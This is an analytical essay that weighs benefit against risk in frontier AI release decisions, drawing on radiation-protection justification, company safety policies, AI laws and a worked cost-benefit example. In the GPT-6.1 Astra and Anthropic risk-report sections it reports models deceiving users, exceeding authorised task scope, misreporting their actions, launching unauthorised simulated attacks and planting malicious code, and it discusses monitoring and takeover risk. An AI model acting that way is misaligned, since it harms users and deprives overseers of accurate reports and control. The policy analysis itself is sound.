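Suppose a town of 10,000 people has an extra dose of 5 mSv a year, and crews can reduce it to 1 mSv. This avoids 40 person-sieverts in the first year, worth $11.4 million at the $285,000 per person-sievert used in earlier examples. If the town starts at 2 mSv, reducing the dose to 1 mSv avoids only 10 person-sieverts, worth $2.85 million, though the crews may have to strip as much soil. If the residents have left and don't intend to return, the work avoids almost no dose.

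The ordinary public limit of 1 mSv makes it hard to stop the cleanup earlier. Callen and McKenna report that people in Japan could not understand why the government accepted 20 mSv in the emergency when the limit had been 1 mSv, and that they concluded anything above 1 mSv was dangerous. The limit was never a boundary between safe and unsafe doses. Still, families may return and shops may reopen if a town is cleaner, and these are benefits even where the reduction in cancer is negligible. But the cleanup exposes crews to some radiation, and another community may have to store the soil.

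At this stage there is time to ask the people concerned. ICRP advised in 2009 that decisions should become less centralised as an emergency turns into a long-term situation. A resident with a personal dosimeter can find out what dose they would receive from living at home and decide whether it is worth accepting.

### Planning for the harm a precaution does

Callen and McKenna argue that those who wrote emergency guidance had forgotten justification. ICRP's message to Japan on 21 March 2011 recommended optimisation and reference levels without mentioning justification, and Callen and McKenna found no evidence that the Japanese government considered it when choosing the 20 mSv criterion. American planners made a similar mistake after the accident. NRC studies in 2012 and 2013 predicted no deaths from a severe accident because everyone within 16 km would leave before the release, but the studies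 did not account for the possibility that the evacuation would kill some elderly people.

ICRP had stated the justification requirement in 2009, but nobody had turned it into instructions that an official could follow on the first night. Officials had a dose criterion ready to use but no ready estimate of how many patients would die on the evacuation buses. Matsumoto and colleagues find that Japan's detailed criteria for evacuating or sheltering still depend on the radiation level in the air and do not cover shortages of staff or supplies.

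Much of this work doesn't require knowing what the next accident will look like. A hospital can work out which patients could survive a sudden move, agree with another hospital to take them, and store enough medicine for those who should wait. The government can decide in advance at what dose each group should leave. It can also set a date on which an order lapses unless somebody justifies it again, so that the order doesn't continue by default. The European booklet *Recommendations and procedures for preparedness and health surveillance of populations* also calls for plans to lift evacuation orders as soon as possible.

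Other precautions, such as banning a product, closing a school or withholding an AI model, can also do harm, and calling them cautious doesn't show that they do more good than harm. An authority that has to act before it knows the facts can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a short, reversible measure than for one that will last for years. But it also has to consider who is harmed and who benefits. In Minamisoma, the oldest residents lost weeks of life on average, while the younger staff gained a few hours. In its current review of justification, ICRP still lists the balance between individual rights and the common good as an open question.

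## Benefit and risk in AI company policies and AI law

A British minister who approves a new type of reactor must conclude that its benefits outweigh the harm to health. Nobody has to reach such a conclusion about a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable yet built. The company that built the model decides whether to release it, under a safety policy the company wrote. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, such policies have served as a foundation for AI laws in the European Union, California and New York. Most of the policies and all of those laws deal mainly with the size of the risk and how to reduce it.

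### Four company policies

Of the four companies in the table, Anthropic comes closest to a justification test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to explaining whether it believes the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have no equivalent commitment. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025).

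| Company | Main test | Who decides | Role of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Weighed against risk in regular public reports |
| OpenAI | Whether risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | None in the test |
| Google DeepMind | Whether the safety case for a dangerous capability is adequate | An internal governance body | A factor in planning safeguards, according to a 2024 announcement |
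| Meta | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe or bring one much closer | Senior managers | A stated consideration, with no method for weighing it |

Anthropic says it wants to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", which closely resembles ICRP's first principle. Every three to six months it publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report, which covers all its public models and some internal ones. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what to do about the models.

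This procedure has several weaknesses as a justification test. The reports are not tied to releases, so the public may use a model for months before Anthropic publishes its weighing of benefits and risks. Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis when it releases a much more capable model, but the analysis doesn't have to cover benefits. The company is both the applicant and the justifying authority, and it earns money from the models it approves.

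Outside reviewers provide only a partial check. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters. The outside trust that helps choose its directors can also ask for a review. The reviewers assess the report's evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree with its main claims and recommend ways to reduce risk. They could dispute a claim about benefits, but Anthropic selects them for their expertise in dangerous AI capabilities, so they may be no better at judging benefit than radiation regulators are.

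OpenAI's test resembles optimisation more than justification. The company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The test may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

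### What a capability threshold leaves out

All four policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models that cross it, the company filters dangerous requests, tightens access controls and protects the models against theft.

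A threshold applies equally to useful and useless models. Suppose one model speeds up the search for new drugs and another is good only for writing spam. Both can go ahead if they are below every threshold, but neither can if they exceed one threshold and their safeguards fall slightly short, even though the drug model might be worth the remaining risk. A threshold can therefore be looser than a justification test in some cases and stricter in others.

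Companies have a practical reason to prefer thresholds. They can test whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus, whereas its benefits depend on what millions of people will do with it. But capabilities can be hard to judge too. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. It revised the definition in July 2026 and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

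Safety specialists also tend to define risk in a way that leaves out benefit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys the unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risk, including how to set criteria, when to accept a risk and whether to deploy a model. The general international standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. The paper gives priority instead to the international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which counts only the probability and severity of harm, because the first aim in a safety-critical field is to protect people.

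That choice is reasonable for a survey of safety problems, but somebody still has to consider the benefits. The medical device standard, ISO 14971, covers both risk and benefit. A manufacturer first tries to reduce each risk to the level it usually accepts. If that isn't practicable, it may examine whether the medical benefit of the particular intended use outweighs the remaining risk.

The intended use is also harder to define for AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that, under established frameworks, a developer should specify what a system is for, but what a frontier model can do depends on the user's instructions and on the other software connected to it. They find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A company that hasn't worked out how people will use a model can't estimate its benefits or risks very well.

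### Marginal risk

Some companies ask how much risk their model adds to what others have already created. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which it cannot do if other tools already make that attack possible. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI attached conditions, such as announcing the change publicly and keeping its safeguards more protective.

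Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The newer policy drops the promise to hold back even if competitors go ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

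The idea behind marginal risk is sound, because withholding a model does little good if every potential attacker can use an equally dangerous one. Similarly, leaving the finished MOX plant idle would not have recovered its construction cost. ICRP's principle also concerns the change a decision makes. But when several companies reason this way at once, nobody can end up responsible for most of the risk.

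Suppose the first powerful model raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by 1 in 1,000. Each similar model after it adds only 1 in 20,000, because attackers already have the first. If five companies each release one of these models, together they raise the chance by 1.2 in 1,000. Yet each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the chance by only 1 in 20,000. The five marginal contributions add up to about a fifth of the total, and no company has to justify the rest.

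If customers could get nearly the same service from a rival, the fifth model also adds little benefit to what society already has. A fair comparison counts benefit and harm in the same way. A company that counts all the good its model does but only the extra harm will almost always find that the benefit outweighs the harm.

A government could avoid the problem by judging all five models together, as it would judge a class or type of practice. A single company can't do that, and Anthropic partly recognises the difficulty in its policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the board and the outside trust must both approve the decision. The company must also describe its competitors, analyse the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is relatively small. These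 safeguards are useful, but both approving bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

### The laws

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains something close to a justification test for police use of live facial recognition, but not for frontier models. Article 5 bans this use in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person. Even then, the police must consider how much harm would occur without the system and how its use would affect the rights of everyone concerned. A court or an independent authority must normally authorise it in advance. The article also bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, much as the Basic Safety Standards rule out radioactive toys.

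The rest of the act is mainly about risk. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce the risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. Neither duty includes showing that the product is worth the remaining risk.

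The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign it. A company that signs writes its own risk acceptance criteria, which state how much risk is acceptable and on what basis. It may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary. The European Commission can overrule the company about risk by restricting or withdrawing a dangerous model, but no one has to make a public finding about benefit.

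California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer must explain how it sets thresholds and reviews its safeguards before deployment. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the commitments in its framework, but the company chooses those commitments.

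This could have made a voluntary promise to weigh benefits enforceable. But Anthropic covers its duties under the California law in a separate document, so the state probably cannot enforce Anthropic's commitment to a risk-benefit determination. OpenAI also has a separate legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with its Preparedness Framework.

Lawmakers in both states had considered stricter rules. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but the governor negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties modelled on California's.

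The word "unreasonable" could have made a model's benefits legally relevant. In the American law of negligence, a risk is traditionally unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct that creates it, so a court applying either ban might have weighed the model's usefulness against its risk. That would have been a weak form of justification, since the company would still have made the first judgement and the court would probably have considered the question only after a dispute or an accident. But it would have given someone outside the company the authority to decide whether the benefit justified the risk, whereas the laws that replaced the bans let outsiders read about the company's judgement.

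### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

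Those failings are more dangerous together. A user can correct an AI agent that exceeds its instructions if the agent reports this accurately, but may never discover the problem otherwise. The risk also grows with the model's usefulness, because nobody is watching when it handles tasks without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that this ability was to be the model's main improvement.

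The company's reported explanation discussed only risk, not benefit. A justification test would probably have led to the same decision. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the only benefit to weigh was the improvement over that model. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so most of the improvement would be delayed rather than lost. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Avoiding a model that deceives its users more often is worth a few weeks' delay.

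OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision also shows that a developer can reject a finished product. Refusal must have been easier because OpenAI could reuse much of its work, whereas BNFL's MOX plant could do only one job.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is a doubtful safety standard, though. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model that stayed on sale. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and planted malicious code in shared projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A company that only requires each model to be as safe as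 the last can keep releasing models with an unacceptable flaw, as long as the flaw doesn't get worse.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but calls it negligent and naive to leave such choices to any private company. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, and the announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference. A company under that pressure may decide differently next time, and a competitor might have chosen differently from the start. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. That would change who makes the decision, but would not by itself make benefit part of the test.

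### Anthropic's rating of "low"

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in its *Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 14 August and covers its models up to 15 July. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The rating had been "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

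The most immediate worry is that a misaligned model working inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. This could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be capable enough to interfere covertly, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause much harm, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also expects its monitoring and other safeguards to stop many of the remaining problems. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent judge of its own trustworthiness.

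METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

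Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and METR's conclusions did not change.

If the rating depends mainly on what current models cannot yet do, it may not apply to the next model. Anthropic's models improve every few months, so a new report every three to six months may be too slow.

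Benefit did play a part this time. A news report carried by Webull says Anthropic found that its models still passed its "societal cost-benefit test", with the benefits of current deployment outweighing the risks it had identified. But Anthropic defines the benefit very broadly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, gives the relevant section's title as "Benefits From Anthropic’s Operating as a Frontier AI company". Under almost the same heading, Anthropic's February report listed the company's efforts to prioritise especially beneficial uses of AI, make risk-reducing practices practical and inform the world about AI.

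These may be real benefits, but they come from the company's existence rather than from any particular model. If having Anthropic at the frontier is good for the world, the argument supports almost any model that keeps it there, including one that is more dangerous and no more useful than the last. The dose estimate for the Rolls-Royce reactor had the same flaw, because it did not depend on the design. A model-by-model test would have to assess the extra benefit of each release.

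Anthropic also gives benefits far less space than risks. In the February report, benefits filled four pages (87–90), and the overall risk-benefit determination shared page 91 with two other sections. In the August report, the section on misalignment alone ran to more than 60 pages. The company disclosed its own safety failures, including that its bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. METR has published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research, but neither was a review of the benefits.

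A low risk needs less benefit to outweigh it, but catastrophes are so large that the exact probability matters. Many people would call both a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million risk low, yet for the same catastrophe, the first needs a benefit a thousand times larger to outweigh it.

### Proposals for a benefit test

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that developers should not impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". This is stricter than ICRP's test, which requires the benefits to outweigh the harms but does not say how certain anyone must be that they do. A model with a large but speculative benefit could pass ICRP's test and fail his. A small net benefit would pass both if it were well proven.

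His rule would make it much harder for a company to rely on hopes about curing diseases or on its own good intentions. But the rule does not specify who judges the evidence, and a developer who sincerely believes its technology will save the world may find the evidence overwhelming even if nobody else does.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has suggested an answer based on drug approval. A drug company has to measure its product's benefits and side effects, and experts with no stake in the company decide whether the benefits are large enough. Tegmark wants independent experts to judge powerful AI in the same way. Of the proposals for AI, this is the closest to radiation protection's model of a justifying authority. The experts would be more independent than some real authorities, since a British minister may judge a reactor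 that the same government is promoting. But a drug trial tests a stated use in a defined group of patients, and the experts would need some substitute for that before they could weigh the harms and benefits of a model that can write software, tutor children and advise on chemistry.

*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, is sometimes mentioned alongside these proposals, but it aims to make developers of high-risk AI present a case that their activities keep risks below a level regulators accept. This would move the burden of proof to the company, as a justification test does. But the case would not have to weigh benefits, so a pointless model could pass if it was safe enough, and a very valuable one could fail. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are similar. The company thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must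 make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

A great advantage of requiring low risk is that regulators don't have to predict how useful a new technology will be. This works well when companies can reach the required level. It is harder when they can't, because somebody then has to decide whether to forbid the model or accept a higher risk, and that decision depends on the model's benefits.

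### Whether a gate would block useful technology

Critics of such gates can point out that nobody could have proved the net benefit of the computer or the internet in advance, because many of their most valuable uses appeared only after people had the technology. A requirement for overwhelming evidence might have stopped both, and the people who would have benefited would never have known. Like the Fukushima evacuation, such a precaution could itself cause deaths, for example by keeping a useful model from doctors.

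Another difficulty is the time justification takes. Britain took two years to justify the Rolls-Royce reactor, and if each AI model went through a process that long, it would be obsolete by the time it was approved. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it with two smaller models the same month and had planned another version for October.

Supporters of a gate can answer much of this objection by adapting the gate. A regulator could approve a class of models and uses, and require a new decision only when a model was much more capable or would be used very differently. Most updates would then need no separate approval. A company could also release a model to a limited group first and use the results as evidence of benefit and harm. This would not reveal every future use, but ICRP's test doesn't require anyone to foresee them all. It requires only that the benefit outweigh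 the expected harm, which would be easy to show for a model with little potential for catastrophe.

Competition is harder to deal with. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defends the company's decision to give up some of its unilateral commitments. He quotes his earlier warning that incomplete enforcement "could end up disadvantaging responsible actors" in a global race. If one country adopts a strict test and others don't, the most dangerous models may come from elsewhere, and the careful country loses the benefits without avoiding much of the risk.

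This is a good reason to seek international agreement and to apply the test to every developer in a market, including foreign ones that want to sell there. It is a weaker reason for having no test at all. Most countries would still gain from knowing whether the models sold to their citizens do more good than harm, and a government that concluded they didn't would have a better case for asking others to join it. A company that argues from competition is also making a claim about net benefit, because it assumes that the world is better off if it keeps competing. It should have to support that claim with evidence, and someone else should judge whether the evidence is good enough.

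## A justification test for an AI model, worked through

ICRP's equation, B = V − (P + X + Y), can be applied to an AI model if someone is willing to put numbers into it. This section does so for a hypothetical company that wants to release a frontier model. The figures are illustrative and cover one year, after which a newer model replaces this one.

The model is worth $40 billion to its users and everyone else who gains from it (V). Building and running it costs $14 billion (P), including $10 billion for training, and safeguards cost $2 billion (X). That leaves $24 billion before subtracting the cost of the risk (Y). For radiation, Y was a collective dose multiplied by a price. Here it is p × L, where p is the probability of catastrophe that the release adds and L is the loss if it happens.

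### The break-even probability

Suppose the catastrophe is an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety policies (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*). At that value, L is $100 trillion. The release breaks even when p × $100 trillion equals $24 billion, which gives a p of 0.00024, or about 1 in 4,200.

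| Added probability of catastrophe (p) | Expected loss (Y) | Net benefit (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | $1 billion | $23 billion |
| 0.0001 | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| 0.00024 | $24 billion | 0 |
| 0.001 | $100 billion | −$76 billion |
| 0.01 | $1 trillion | −$976 billion |

An expert who believes the top row would approve the model, and one who believes the bottom row would refuse it by a huge margin. In the radiation example at the start, a 15% error in the benefit was enough to reverse the result. Here the same error would only lower the break-even point from 0.00024 to 0.00018, which hardly matters when estimates of p differ by a factor of a thousand.

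If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, L would be $80,000 trillion and the break-even p would fall to 0.0000003, or about 1 in 3.3 million. The release would then fail on every row of the table. This value of L doesn't include people who would otherwise have been born later.

### Estimates of the benefit

The best published figures for V cover all AI chatbots together. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up every such tool for a month in return for a randomly chosen payment of $1 to $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this gives a consumer surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the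 total had reached $183 billion by July 2026 because there were more users, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

The invented model's $24 billion is about 13% of that total, which is plausible for a leading product. But half of the users in the March survey would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. People who used several chatbots didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this may be because the tools are close substitutes. If they are, and one model were withdrawn, its users would lose much less than its share of the $183 billion, because most of them would switch to another.

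The survey also leaves out company profits and any effects on other people, good or bad, such as faster scientific discovery or lost expertise. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, so the true surplus may be higher. For models that anyone can download, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that studies of economic impact are limited, and uses estimates for open science and open-source software instead.

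### Estimates of the probability

Published probabilities mostly describe AI as a whole. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. His own benchmark is a one-off risk of 1% over the next decade or two. If 100 major releases shared that 1% equally, each would add a probability of 0.0001, which is more than 300 times the break-even point for a catastrophe that kills everyone. But the most capable models probably carry most of the risk.

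Other figures are closer to the risk of a single decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with a model's help. If one such weapon in ten led to ten million deaths, p would be 0.00001 and the invented release would pass the test easily. Greenblatt (2025) is more pessimistic. In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, he estimates that letting anyone download models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, and one reader replied that it seemed too low.

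A company's own estimate of p needs a further correction, because the argument behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its reasoning is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the invented company calculates that p is 0.00001, but there is a 5% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and in that case p is 0.01. The first term is 0.0000095 and the second is 0.0005, so the total is about 0.00051. A release that seemed to pass by $23 billion now fails by about $27 billion.

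With these numbers, the release fails if the chance of a serious flaw is more than about 2.3%, which is a demanding standard. Ord and colleagues use data on retractions to suggest that 0.1% to 1% of scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. AI risk reports are newer and harder to check than most scientific papers. METR's doubts about Anthropic's report are one sign that the chance of a flaw can be substantial.

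The same problem arose with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. One physicist put the chance that it would create a dangerous black hole below 1 in 10^40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the upper limit on the risk is then mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. A second, independent argument for safety lowers that limit, because both arguments would have to be wrong for the collider to be dangerous, but a more precise estimate does not.

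### Two uses of one model

The result also depends on which uses the company asks permission for. Suppose use A is everyday work such as programming and tutoring, and use B is detailed advice on growing viruses, which vaccine researchers want and a terrorist could exploit.

| | Benefit after costs (V − P − X) | p | Y | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | $22 billion | 0.00002 | $2 billion | $20 billion |
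| Use B | $2 billion | 0.0002 | $20 billion | −$18 billion |
| Both together | $24 billion | 0.00022 | $22 billion | $2 billion |

If the company applies for the whole model, the model passes by $2 billion. If the company has to justify each use, A (the tutoring) passes by $20 billion and B (the virology advice) fails by $18 billion. The tutoring's net benefit offsets the virology advice's net harm, and a regulator who sees only the bottom row won't notice. Ahmed and Daw wrote that a practice becomes more justifiable as its net benefit rises, so a regulator ought to look at the separate uses when a model passes narrowly.

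This calculation assumes that the risks of the two uses can be added and that the company can offer one use without the other. Adding the risks is reasonable when the probabilities are small and the uses don't interact. If an attacker can combine the uses, for example by having the model write software that runs the laboratory equipment, the total risk is greater than the sum.

The bigger difficulty with a general-purpose model is separating its uses. The same biology that helps a student also helps an attacker, and users can lie about why they are asking. Some risks, such as theft of the model or the model pursuing its own aims inside the company, don't depend on which services the company sells. Training costs are also hard to divide between uses, because dropping use B would save the company almost none of them.

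Partial separation may still be enough. Suppose a filter costs $1 billion, blocks use B for honest customers and removes 90% of the risk from dishonest ones. This eliminates the $2 billion benefit from B and leaves $2 billion of its expected harm. The balance is 22 − 1 − 2 − 2 = $17 billion, compared with $2 billion for the unfiltered model. With the same filter cost and lost benefit, a filter is worth having if it removes more than 15% of the risk from B.

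A filter gives much less protection if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because users can then retrain the model to remove its restrictions. Publishing the weights is therefore better treated as a separate practice from selling access to the same model. Greenblatt assesses it separately, comparing publication with a world where equally capable models exist only behind good safeguards. He estimates that publication would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a terrible pandemic, and values them at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that open weights would raise GDP by the 0.1% to 1% or so needed to match that.

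He nevertheless concludes that publication would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could use the models to study AI safety, and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. Both might reduce the chance that AI systems later take over, which he puts at roughly 30%. A small reduction would be enough. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, lowering its probability by 1 in 80,000 would save 100,000 lives on average. Nobody can measure a change that small in a risk that uncertain, so whether the expected benefits exceed the harms depends on a judgement about the value of safety research. Greenblatt seems aware of this, since he declines to campaign for publication and says it would be a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision.

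### Compared with what?

So far the invented release has been compared with a world in which nobody offers a similar model. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a simple baseline of this kind, the value attained if no AI agent is deployed. But a company deciding on a release usually has competitors with models of their own, and it has already paid for training. The table shows how this changes the invented example, assuming a rival's model would give users half of the $40 billion anyway.

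| Compared with | V | P + X | Left before risk | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar model | $40 billion | $16 billion | $24 billion | 0.00024 |
| A rival's similar model | $20 billion | $16 billion | $4 billion | 0.00004 |
| Shelving a model already trained | $40 billion | $6 billion | $34 billion | 0.00034 |
| Shelving it when a rival's model is on sale | $20 billion | $6 billion | $14 billion | 0.00014 |

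A rival lowers the break-even point, but it may lower the added risk by more. If the model would add 0.0003 to the probability of catastrophe on its own, it fails by $6 billion. If attackers could use the rival's model instead, and this one adds only a twentieth as much risk, Y falls to $1.5 billion and the release passes by $2.5 billion. But if the rival would supply three-quarters of the benefit, V is only $10 billion, which doesn't cover the costs, so the release fails even with no added risk. The company could still profit by taking customers from the rival, so the problem wouldn't show up in its profits.

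OpenAI used a comparison of this kind for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing models. They found that it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance the frontier, and this contributed to the decision to release it. The finding is useful evidence about the added risk, but it doesn't show that the existing level of risk was acceptable.

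The assumption that a rival will go ahead can also be self-fulfilling. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competitors who share the damage from a catastrophe but gain by deploying first. For some range of values, each deploys early even though deployment is a net loss once the expected damage is counted. This range widens as the catastrophe gets worse. An authority that can bind both competitors should therefore not take either one's release as given.

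Money already spent on training has the same effect on the test as BNFL's construction costs at Sellafield. With a p of 0.0003, the model fails by $6 billion if the company applies the test before training and passes by $4 billion if it applies the test afterwards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a similar habit in AI safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the work on AI makes the argument only when the model is ready for deployment. The paper's concern is safety, but starting earlier would also help with cost.

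Withholding a model can also do harm, as the Fukushima evacuation did. The equation already includes most of that harm. If the model would help doctors save 1,000 lives, those lives are part of V, and counting them again as a harm of withholding the model would double the benefit. The exception is a model that reduces another danger, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do. That reduction should be subtracted from p, which could then become negative.

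The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that there is no risk-free baseline, because 170,000 people die every day and an AI far more capable than humans might prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without such an AI, and 1,400 if it is built and doesn't kill everyone. If p is the probability that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%.

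That number compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, waiting is often the best choice in his models, usually for less than ten years. Refusing the hypothetical release would also normally delay it. A three-month delay would cost at most about $6 billion, a quarter of the year's net benefit, and would be worthwhile if it lowered p by more than 0.00006.

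Bostrom's argument can still outweigh everything else in a calculation like this one. At $10 million a life, ending all those deaths an hour sooner would be worth about $71 billion, or three times the model's net benefit. A company could claim that almost any release would bring that end an hour closer, and nobody could disprove it. The same release would presumably bring the dangers of superintelligence an hour closer too.

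### Objections to pricing a catastrophe

A loss of $80,000 trillion is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, so it is hard to take literally. The calculation is easier to understand per person. $24 billion shared among eight billion people is $3 each, and a p of 0.0000003 gives each of them a 3 in 10 million chance of being killed. Anyone who values a small risk of death at the usual American rate would find $3 just enough to accept that risk. But most of them won't get the $3, because the benefit goes mainly to the model's users and owner, while everyone bears the risk.

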